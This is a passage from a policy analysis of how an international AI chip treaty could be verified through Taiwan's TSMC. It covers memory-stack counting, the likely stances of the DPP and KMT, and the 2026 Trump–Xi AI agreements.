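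Memory production offers a partial check, because most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korean companies and South Korea is a UN member that could sign the treaty. The number of memory stacks its factories send to Taiwan limits how many AI chips Taiwan can make from them. If South Korea ships 8 million stacks and each chip uses eight, TSMC can make at most 1 million chips from them. If importing countries register 950,000, someone has to explain the missing 50,000, which could be broken, in storage or hidden. The calculation would need adjusting for different chip models and for memory that Micron makes in Taiwan. Chips that stay in Taiwan's data centers would also have to be registered there.

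The US-Taiwan arrangement would provide the best evidence, since inspectors could compare the factory's records with what arrived elsewhere. Checks after export would be easiest to start because they need the least from Taipei. They could run while governments negotiated access to the factories, and the memory count would give an early idea of how many chips the checks were missing.

### What the DPP and KMT might accept

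The positions in this table are inferences from the parties' views on China, the United States and TSMC.

| Design | DPP | KMT |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan matches the rules unilaterally | Probably yes | Probably yes, if the records stay in Taipei |
| US-Taiwan arrangement that others recognize | Yes, if Beijing cannot choose the inspectors or define Taiwan's status | Perhaps, if Beijing has agreed and Washington does not get TSMC's records |
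| Checks only after chips leave | Probably yes | Probably yes |

The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities under governments of both parties, so neither party rejects all foreign inspectors. The DPP government also wants a larger international role. At the SEMICON show in September 2026, it used the chip industry to seek closer cooperation with Europe and other "like-minded partners", according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026). Deputy Foreign Minister Francois Wu said at the show that Taiwan uses technology "to connect with the world, not to control it". An agreement that made Taiwan a necessary partner in AI safety would fit that message.

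The DPP's main difficulty would be China's role in the scheme. Lai's government insists that Taiwan and the People's Republic are not subordinate to each other, so it could not sign a text describing TSMC's plants as Chinese. It might accept a list of plants with no mention of sovereignty. It would find Chinese access to production records harder to defend, because the DPP has spent years warning voters about Chinese theft of chip technology.

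The KMT might be more flexible about names, since it already accepts the one-China formula of the 1992 Consensus. If Beijing approved an agreement, the KMT could also present it as a way to reduce tension. But unless the records stayed in Taipei, the party would probably attack a special American right to inspect TSMC, as it attacked the company's investment in Arizona.

Checks after export would be easiest for both parties to accept because nobody would enter a fab. The other two designs would require a law, and the parties' combined objections could block it even if each party accepted most of the plan.

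### The US-China summits of 2026

Washington and Beijing are still far from an agreement that would need access to TSMC. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A safety channel lets officials warn each other about problems but gives neither side a way to count the other's chips.

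Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Harack and colleagues consider rules on AI weapons among the hardest to verify, even after five years of work. Factory records would not help much, because a chip count can't show whether a person approved a strike.

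*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that the summit left unresolved. An international scheme would require Beijing to help monitor a supply chain that Washington is trying to keep it from using. Beijing might ask for better chips in return, but Congress is moving to restrict its access to them.

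MIRI's researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for their treaty, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The new channel could be a small first step of that kind. Talks between Washington and Beijing would at least avoid a vote on Taiwan's status, whereas members of a United Nations scheme would immediately have to decide how Resolution 2758 applied to TSMC's factories. The IAEA mostly avoided this problem by keeping an agreement its board had approved before the resolution, but a new chip agency would have no such agreement.

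Taiwan would not take part in talks between the United States and China, so it would need to give American negotiators its conditions early. The most important would be a list of plants that does not mention sovereignty, a right to reject inspectors, and limits on what the council can see. Once the two governments had agreed on a text, Taiwan could still refuse to open its factories, but it would be blamed for the failure of a deal that the United States, its main protector, had reached with China, its main threat.
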